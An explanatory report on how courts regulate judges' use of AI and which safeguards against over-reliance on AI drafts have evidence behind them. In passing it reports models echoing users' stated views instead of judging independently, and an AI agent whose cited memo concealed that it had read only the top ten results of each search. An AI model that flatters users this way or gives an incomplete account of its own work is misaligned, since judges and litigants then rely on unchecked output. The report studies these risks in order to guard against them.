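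The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary guidance for England and Wales is much shorter, but its duty to read the underlying documents would have helped Halden more than a long list of forbidden tasks, because a judge who obeyed it would have had the email in front of her. The guidance does not specify whether she must read the file before the summary, and nobody outside the court would know if she hadn't read the file at all.

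The US guidance focuses on responsibility and verification. It recommends checking all AI-generated content and being extremely cautious with novel legal questions. It holds both the people who use AI and those who approve its use accountable, which would cover a judge whose clerk drafts with a chatbot. But a duty to check what the software wrote would not have led Judge Lind to the email that the software left out.

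Brazil permits far more AI drafting than Quebec does, as long as the text follows the judge's instructions and the judge completes the final version. Its distinctive requirement is an automatic log. A court that records every AI-assisted ruling can later compare how often appeal courts reverse rulings written with and without AI, but the log does not show whether the judge read the case file.

The Pakistani judgment explicitly warns about automation bias and says that human judges must keep ultimate authority, but it sets out a principle more than a procedure. According to Abbasi, the judgment also cites a study in which GPT-4 hallucinated in 58% of legal answers, a figure that is probably out of date for later models.

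Older law also sometimes examines how a judge reached a decision. Lee discusses *Cojocaru*, a Canadian case in which a trial judge copied large parts of the reasons from one side's written arguments. The Supreme Court of Canada held that copying invalidates a judgment only if a reasonable person would conclude that the judge did not consider the issues and decide them independently.

Lee thinks a judgment written with AI would probably fail this test. That seems too sweeping, because a judge can adopt an AI draft after careful thought, just as a judge can adopt a lawyer's good argument. But copying from a lawyer's brief is easy to see because both texts are in the file, while the parties usually cannot see an AI draft to compare it with the ruling.

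None of the five sets of rules clearly requires a judge to tell the parties that AI helped to write a ruling. The reason given in the English guidance is that judges do not usually have to describe their preparatory work. That made sense when judges prepared with a law library and a clerk, but if the parties knew that AI had summarized the file, they would have a reason to check for omissions. Brun's court went beyond all five sets of rules by sending the summary to the lawyers, although this did not help her. From December 2027, the AI Act is expected to require European courts to tell people when a high-risk system assists in decisions about them, but not to show them the system's output.

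### The stalled US rule on AI evidence

Proposed Rule 707, the best-known attempt to make binding federal rules on AI in American courts, covers evidence that parties offer at trial, not judges' use of AI. It would apply when a party offers a machine's output without an expert witness and the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. The party would have to show that the output met the standards for expert evidence, including sufficient data and reliable methods.

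Suppose Halden asks an AI system to estimate its lost sales and offers the answer as evidence without calling an expert. Under Rule 707, the judge could admit the estimate only if Halden showed that it was reliable. But if the judge privately asked a chatbot for an estimate, Rule 707 would not apply, even though the chatbot's answer might have more influence on the award. Quebec's guidelines, however, advise judges against using AI to find outside information that could affect the decision and that the parties have not had a chance to dispute.

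The proposal went out for public comment in August 2025 and drew more than 70 written comments, according to Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking on AI Hits Pause*. In May 2026, the responsible committee decided not to recommend the rule for the time being. The committee revised the text and planned further study, according to Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) mentions a small conference planned for the fall. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was at least three years from taking effect.

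Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that by November 2026 officials were moving toward shelving the project on AI rules because of the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and disagreement over how to define AI. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has drafted a separate rule on deepfakes but has not yet approved it, according to its *Meeting Agenda* (2026). Under the draft, a party that calls an item fake would first have to produce some evidence that it is, and the other side would then have to prove that the item was probably genuine.

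Opponents reasonably argue that Rule 707 is unnecessary. LexVisio reports that the American Bar Association called it redundant, and judges can already exclude unreliable expert evidence. But Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) notes that the evidence rules still don't squarely prevent a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

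A task force is addressing the judiciary's own use of AI separately, without a formal rule. According to a Reuters report relayed by InternetUA in September 2026, the 24-member group has identified more than 60 issues and prepared 30 recommendations, and more guidance may follow within a year. Abandoning Rule 707 would therefore not affect the advice to judges. Even if adopted, the rule would not have covered what Judge Lind should do with the Halden draft.

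### The case against stricter rules

Careful checking can take more time than AI saves. Suppose a summary saves a judge five hours of reading, but a rule requires the judge to compare it with the whole file, which takes six. The judge would do better to read the file without the summary. Quebec's guidelines note that verification may cancel out the gains. A rule requiring full comparison may protect litigants, but in an overloaded court it also makes others wait longer for a hearing.

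Broad restrictions can also block uses that carry little risk. In the federal appeals court for the western United States, people without lawyers filed 49% of appeals last year, many of them handwritten. The court uses AI to turn the handwritten ones into readable text, which helps the people least able to pay for a typed brief. Quebec's advice against entering protected information or notes on a pending case into AI is sensible for a public chatbot, but a similar ban on all tools could rule out a secure transcription system.

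Strict rules may also lead judges to hide their use of AI. The intern in Judge Neals's chambers used ChatGPT despite a ban. A judge who discloses AI use risks an appeal and perhaps a newspaper story, and can usually avoid both by saying nothing. If courts could detect violations of a mandatory disclosure rule only through invented citations, the most careful users would be the least likely to be caught. Brazil's automatic log doesn't rely on judges' honesty, but it covers only tools that the court controls. If the approved tool is much worse than a private chatbot, the log may miss the most important uses.

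This objection is stronger against bans and public disclosure requirements than against rules in general. Without rules, judges would have less reason to hide their use of AI, but courts would also have less reason to ask about it. Lee also points out that guidelines restrict individual judges even though the underlying problem is workload, which governments control.

Finally, rules about technology go out of date. The English guidance, last updated in October 2025, discourages using public chatbots for legal analysis because current ones "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". Posner and Saran have since found that GPT-5 applied a legal rule to agreed facts more reliably than federal judges did. A judge who notices that this reason no longer holds may conclude that the advice is outdated too, even though a convincing analysis can still rest on an incomplete summary.

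Definitions have the same problem. Quebec's guidelines cover generative AI, including some translation and transcription tools, but search engines, word processors and legal databases increasingly contain it too. Judges may use it without noticing, and a rule that applies to every use could cover almost all the software on their computers. The duty to read the underlying documents is easier to keep up to date, because it does not depend on what the software is or how well it performs. But that duty also takes the most time, so a busy court will find it the hardest to enforce.

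## Which safeguards keep the decision with the judge?

Courts can rarely enforce a duty to read the file, so they also need working methods that help judges notice a faulty draft. Researchers have tested several, mostly on people who are not judges.

### Recording a view before seeing the AI's

In a decide-first procedure, the judge reads the file, writes down a provisional outcome with the main reasons, and only then opens the AI's draft. Shenzhen's judges also decide before the model writes, but software organizes the file for them first. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas who co-wrote the survey of US judges, sometimes decides a case in an area of law he knows well and then has AI draft the ruling, according to Minnesota Lawyer (2026).

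*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports the best test in a legal setting. In the study, 150 members of the public judged three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed the same way. They rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. In the third case, a supposed AI system gave the opposite of the answer the witness statements supported. About half the participants gave their rating before seeing the AI's answer, and the rest gave it afterward.

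Of those who judged first, 66% got the third case right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the AI's wrong answer. But those who judged first then saw the AI's answer too and had to confirm or modify it. After that step, only 43% were right, not significantly more than the 34% in the other group at the same step. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, produced the same pattern.

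Few participants adopted the AI's answer. Of the 74 who judged first, 10 did so, while another 32 ended up at "medium". The wrong advice mostly made people unsure. Judge Lind has no middle option in the Halden case, because she must either allow or dismiss the claim.

Experts also move toward advice after giving their own view. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an estimate, saw an AI's estimate and then made a final one. On average, they moved about halfway toward the AI's estimate (a weight of advice of 0.51), whether or not this made them more accurate.

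Deciding first therefore protects the judge's first view better than it protects the final ruling. A court could strengthen this safeguard by asking judges to record why they changed their minds. Agudo and colleagues suggest that a third person should settle disagreements between the human and the AI, which would be expensive in an overloaded court. Participants in their experiments had all the evidence, unlike a judge who has read only a summary.

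The procedure can also make people ignore good advice. According to *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), experts who decide first are less likely to use an AI's advice even when the AI is more accurate than they are. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested both orders on 70 US doctors, who scored 85% on diagnostic cases when they saw the AI's analysis first, 82% when they gave their own first, and 75% without AI. The difference between the orders was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to detect a gap of less than about ten points.

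Doctors who saw the AI's advice first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who decided first. Those who decided first took about a minute longer per case, on cases of ten to eleven minutes, though the difference in time could be due to chance. The AI alone scored nearly 90%, so the trial mostly measured the disadvantages of deciding first when the advice is good.

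### Interfaces that make the user think first

Software can also use features called cognitive forcing functions to make people stop and think before they accept an answer. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, which Agudo and colleagues describe, participants looked for the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish. When the AI was wrong, those who had to answer before seeing its suggestion did better and followed it less often. Some still followed it, and participants tended to dislike the designs that worked best.

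Later tests on longer texts are less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before the review, some participants answered questions about what the plan assumed, some considered what would happen if one step changed, some did both, and a comparison group did neither.

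People who examined the assumptions accepted faulty drafts least often. The difference was significant against the "what if" group, but not against people who had no prompt. After adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group was less accurate than the comparison group. The paper's summary recommends the assumptions prompt for reducing over-reliance, but these results don't establish that it works better than no prompt. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, so asking judges which prompt they like would be a poor way to choose one.

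Other studies had better results. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on predicting diabetes in which guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which questions about a language model's answer helped people spot flawed claims.

Dominguez Braswell proposes a checkpoint where the judge frames the issue and then sees that framing next to the parties' own. If the judge's version follows one side's brief almost word for word, the judge may have anchored on it. She wants the checkpoint to take seconds and to stay within what the parties submitted. Nobody has tested this on judges, and a judge who sees the prompt in all 744 of their cases could easily start clicking through it.

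People also check more when mistakes have consequences for them. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered hard questions about movies and could always decline to answer. With AI available, almost nobody declined, even though its advice was usually wrong. When accuracy affected their pay, people consulted and followed the AI less and got more answers right, but they still declined far less often than people without AI.

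A judge can't decline to decide a case, but she can leave a finding open and ask the parties about it. A drafting tool could make this easier by offering "not established" as an option next to every factual finding. In the Halden case, asking both sides about notice would probably have revealed the email.

### Explanations and confidence displays

An AI's explanation may not help people spot a bad recommendation. *Is That Clear?* reports that explanations can make people accept both right and wrong recommendations more often, without improving the joint result of person and AI. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online workers made decisions about tutoring with an AI's help. When they saw only the AI's answer, and that answer was wrong, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and online workers 76%. Adding the AI's written reasoning increased over-reliance, while highlighting the relevant text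 made no notable difference.

*AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. An AI-drafted ruling consists largely of explanation, so these findings suggest that its reasons may not be a reliable safeguard.

Confidence displays have a better record. *First Impressions* cites a study of housing estimates in which showing the model's confidence helped people trust it more appropriately.

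A confidence display helps only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. Suppose a system marks 100 findings as "90% certain" and 30 of them are false. A judge who takes the label literally will expect 10 mistakes and check too little. Confidence scores also cover only what the text contains, so the Halden summary could rightly show high confidence in every date it gave and still omit the email.

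### Arguments for both sides

An AI can present the evidence for and against each possible outcome without recommending one. *From Evidence to Decision* explores this approach, known as evaluative AI. For Halden, the software would search the file for evidence that the buyer gave notice, and separately for evidence that the buyer did not. The first search would be much more likely than a request for a general summary to find page 612.

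Everett and colleagues used a related design. Their system analyzed the case, then listed where its analysis matched or differed from the doctor's, along with criticisms of each diagnosis. Doctors scored clearly higher with it than without it, whereas an earlier trial of an ordinary chatbot on the same cases had found no significant gain. The design may explain the difference, but so may the doctors' experience with generative AI. The trial's preprint, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), reports that 32% of doctors in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the new one.

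Two-sided output takes longer to read and can make a weak argument look stronger than it is. In Brun's case the dates settled the question of the time limit, so a balanced list of arguments about it would have misled Judge Lind.

AI may also give too little attention to issues that the parties barely discuss. Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, had a model write questions for judges to ask at a hearing. Its questions gave each issue about as much attention as the parties' briefs did, while judges often use hearings to probe what the parties have avoided. Brun's winning argument took up one paragraph of a 40-page defense, so a model that followed the briefs' emphasis might well have neglected it.

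### Links to sources

Links to sources, such as the footnotes in JudgeGPT, let a judge open the document behind each statement. In *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), Elliott Ash, who helped run the JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan, argues that the way to fix hallucinations is to connect models to a tool that searches for and verifies sources. The researchers did not report how often JudgeGPT hallucinated, so the trial does not show how well this worked.

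The best experimental evidence is the Los Angeles study of default judgments, in which law students did better with an assistant that quoted its sources. But the assistant also divided the work into narrow questions, so it is unclear how much the quotations contributed.

Links make it easy to catch a real source cited for the wrong point. Ho and Martin asked a Westlaw tool to compare several states' open meeting laws. For Pennsylvania, it analyzed a law on municipal pensions, an error that anyone who opened that law would have noticed.

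Incomplete searches are harder to catch. Ho and Martin also asked an AI agent to analyze public comments on the repeal of some environmental regulations. In 18 minutes it searched a docket of 88,800 comments, read more than 500,000 words and wrote a memo with precise citations. They discovered only by inspecting its steps that it had retrieved just the top ten results of each search. A judge who checked every citation in the memo would still not have known what was missing. A list of the searches the software ran and the documents it never opened would help a judge see such gaps better than more links would.

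### Less agreeable and less human-sounding replies

A second opinion has little value if the AI copies the first. Everett and colleagues instructed their system to analyze each case independently before considering the doctor's view. In a sample of 58 cases, the list it produced in that first step contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had already received them, and 3% of the time when it had not.

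*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested how clinicians' notes affect AI diagnoses, using 61 published medical cases and 21 versions of eight models. When models were given notes that missed the right diagnosis, they included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's almost stayed the same. When the notes contained the right diagnosis, models included it 20.4 points more often, partly because they repeated it from the notes.

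The simplest protection is to have the software complete and store its analysis before it receives the judge's view. This requires almost nothing extra, but the model then can't build on a good idea from the judge. Lopez and colleagues found a partial alternative. In the three models they tried, telling the model that the clinician was uncertain recovered the accuracy lost to bad notes and kept the benefit of good ones.

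They also ran each case 20 times and kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half the runs. The share of potentially fatal suggestions that models repeated from the clinician's notes fell from 32.1% to 5.3%. A court should not use this filter on summaries, because it would delete an email that only two of 20 summaries mentioned. A judge should instead look up the items on which the summaries differ.

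The evidence for making replies sound less human is weaker. In the experiments on personal conflicts, agreement mattered more than a friendly tone. In the medical search experiment, expressing doubt in the first person worked better than an impersonal disclaimer, although it sounds more human. Courts should therefore worry more about whether a system contradicts the judge when it should than about how human it sounds. When Ho and Martin gave a model a question that misstated what a Supreme Court case had decided, its reasoning relied on the mistake.

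### Limits on tasks, and practice without AI

A court can allow AI to check citations or build a chronology but not to propose an outcome. This keeps the software away from the decisions that matter most, and the training in Pakistan moved judges toward narrower tasks. But limits can shift once a court starts using a tool. In February 2026 the Los Angeles Superior Court began testing a system from the company Learned Hand that drafts orders and writes research memos. CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026) reports that judges were using it mainly in civil cases, but that internal documents indicated its use might extend to criminal ones.

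A complete ban would keep judges from using AI, and Ho and Martin argue that judges who never use it will find it harder to examine litigants' use of it, for example by asking which search terms a system chose. No experiment has compared courts with different lists of permitted tasks.

Judges also need to keep the skills that reviewing a draft requires. Two experiments on radiologists show why. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram study in which suggestions attributed to an AI were wrong for 12 of the last 40 images. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that false AI findings swayed inexperienced readers but not very experienced ones, though the study had only nine readers.

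Experience evidently helps, but neither study tested whether regular practice without AI preserves that benefit. If a judge with 744 cases a year handled one in 20 without AI, and each of those took three hours longer, this would add about 112 hours, or 14 working days, to the judge's year. Choosing those cases at random would also let the court compare the judge's unaided rulings with the rest.

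### Logs, sample reviews and override rates

Courts can also look for over-reliance across many cases by keeping a log of the judge's provisional view, the AI's draft, which documents the judge opened and what changed. Ho and Martin recommend recording the model and its version too, because an update may make a result impossible to reproduce.

Such a log also records how a judge thinks. Dominguez Braswell wants it to have the same protection as a judge's notes, and opposes using it to build profiles of how judges decide. Without that protection, judges might write their provisional views with their superiors in mind. In courts that already monitor judges closely, as China's do, a detailed log could add to the pressure to conform.

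In a sample review, a second person reads the whole file and compares it with the ruling. This is the most direct way to find omissions, but it is slow. If 3% of drafts contain a serious error, a sample of 50 cases will include one or two such drafts on average, and has a 22% chance of including none.

How often officials override a tool is easy to measure but hard to interpret. In Catalonia, officials use a tool called RisCanvi to assess the risk that prisoners will reoffend. Agudo and colleagues cite a report that officials disagreed with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the people it classed as high-risk went on to reoffend. These figures don't establish that officials defer to the tool. A high-risk label does not mean that someone will probably reoffend, so the 18% figure alone doesn't show that officials should have disagreed more often. A second person must also approve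 any change, which discourages officials from making one.

A judge who rejects few drafts may be receiving good ones, and a high rejection rate does not prove that the judge controls the decision. If 30 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, a judge who rejects 300 at random will look independent but catch only about nine of the errors and reject about 291 good drafts. To assess either judge, the court has to know which drafts were wrong.

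### An invented audit with planted errors

A court can test whether a judge catches errors in AI drafts by planting the errors itself. Researchers call this a reliance drill. In an invented example, a court builds training files with no real parties and gives a judge 50 drafts that each contain one serious planted error, mixed with sound drafts. Without the sound drafts, a judge who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

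The judge catches 41 of the 50 errors, or 82%. With so few drafts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 69% to 90%. Now suppose the judge handles 744 real cases a year, the 2025 average in Shenzhen, that AI drafts every ruling, and that 3% of the drafts contain a serious error. The judge would receive about 22 faulty drafts a year and miss

$$744 \times 0.03 \times (1 - 0.82) \approx 4.$$

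The result depends heavily on what goes into it:

| Assumption | Faulty drafts a year | Errors the judge misses |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 22 | 4 |
| True catch rate anywhere from 69% to 90% | 22 | 2 to 7 |
| Errors in 1% of drafts | 7 | 1 |
| Errors in 10% of drafts | 74 | 13 |
| Judge catches only half of real errors | 22 | 11 |

The audit does not measure the 3%, which the court would have to estimate by having people read complete files. Its results are also reliable only if planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. Suppose 25 of the planted errors were invented citations and the judge caught them all, while the other 25 were omissions and the judge caught 16. If every real error were an omission, the judge would miss 36% of them, or eight a year.

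Judges may also be more careful when they know someone is testing them, or when errors are common. To plant 50 errors at a realistic rate of 3%, the court would need almost 1,700 drafts, far too many for one judge. It could instead spread the drafts over 50 judges and measure the catch rate for the whole court. That would also avoid unfair rankings, since a judge who caught 35 of 50 errors would have an interval of 56% to 81%, which overlaps with the first judge's.

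The court must not plant errors in real cases to make the test more realistic, because a litigant could lose if the judge missed one.

### Test environments run by the judiciary

Judges need somewhere to run such tests without exposing confidential files. Ho and Martin propose a secure "playground" that the judiciary controls. Judges could put the same question to models from several companies, inspect the sources and intermediate steps, and compare the results with cases whose outcome they already know. The playground would start with public records only.

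The contracts would forbid companies from training on judges' inputs, storing them or using them to build profiles, and would require notice when a model changes significantly. Without such terms, an AI company that was a party to a lawsuit might learn from a judge's questions how the judge was thinking. Ho and Martin also want to stop vendors from giving judges a special version of a product. They cite Uber, which once identified police regulators and showed them a fake version of its app with cars that never arrived.

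The cost appears manageable. Stanford runs a similar platform for nearly 40,000 students and staff with one or two full-time engineers, some part-time help and tens of thousands of dollars a month in model fees. South Korea's Supreme Court, by contrast, has spent more than $7 million developing its own model.

The National Center for State Courts (NCSC), a US nonprofit, opened an AI sandbox for judges and court staff in January 2025 and keeps their data in a private cloud, according to its *AI Sandbox offers a testing ground for judges and court staff* (2025). Its own tool is based on ChatGPT. According to NCSC's *AI sandbox*, users receive a notice if they leave the secure area to try commercial products.

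Judges can also test AI on cases they have already decided. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* describes how Rodriguez wrote a 130-page ruling in the traditional way, released it, and then had AI draft one from the public filings. The experiment posed no risk to the parties, and the judge could compare the draft with his own complete analysis.

### Which safeguards have the best evidence?

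The safeguards below are ranked by evidence of benefit, strongest first. Experiments on people's decisions count for more than tests of models alone, and safeguards tested only as part of a larger package rank lower.

| Safeguard | Best evidence | Tested on judges? |
|---|---|---|
| Recording a view first | Better first judgments in both of Agudo and colleagues' experiments, but wrong advice still spoiled many final ones | Not with AI; Chinese judges were less biased when they wrote reasons first |
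| Source links and quotations | Law students did better with an assistant that quoted its sources, among other features | JudgeGPT had links, but the trial did not test them separately |
| Hiding the judge's view from the model | Strong effects on models' answers; effect on people's decisions unknown | No |
| Training and limits on tasks | Training changed what judges used AI for; effect on missed errors unknown | Yes, for training |
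| Prompts to think | Some good results, but no clear gain over no prompt on AI drafts | No |
| Confidence displays | Better-calibrated trust in numerical estimates | No |
| Arguments for both sides | Part of a system that helped doctors | No |
| Practice without AI | Experienced radiologists resisted errors better, but nobody tested practice itself | No |
| Less human-sounding replies | Tone had little effect | No |
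| Explanations | Often increased acceptance of wrong answers | No |

The institutional measures are harder to rank because they detect over-reliance more than they prevent it. Planted errors have the best support because the radiology experiments used them to measure how many mistakes reviewers accept. Logs and sample reviews can reveal problems, but no trial has shown that they or test environments make judges more careful.
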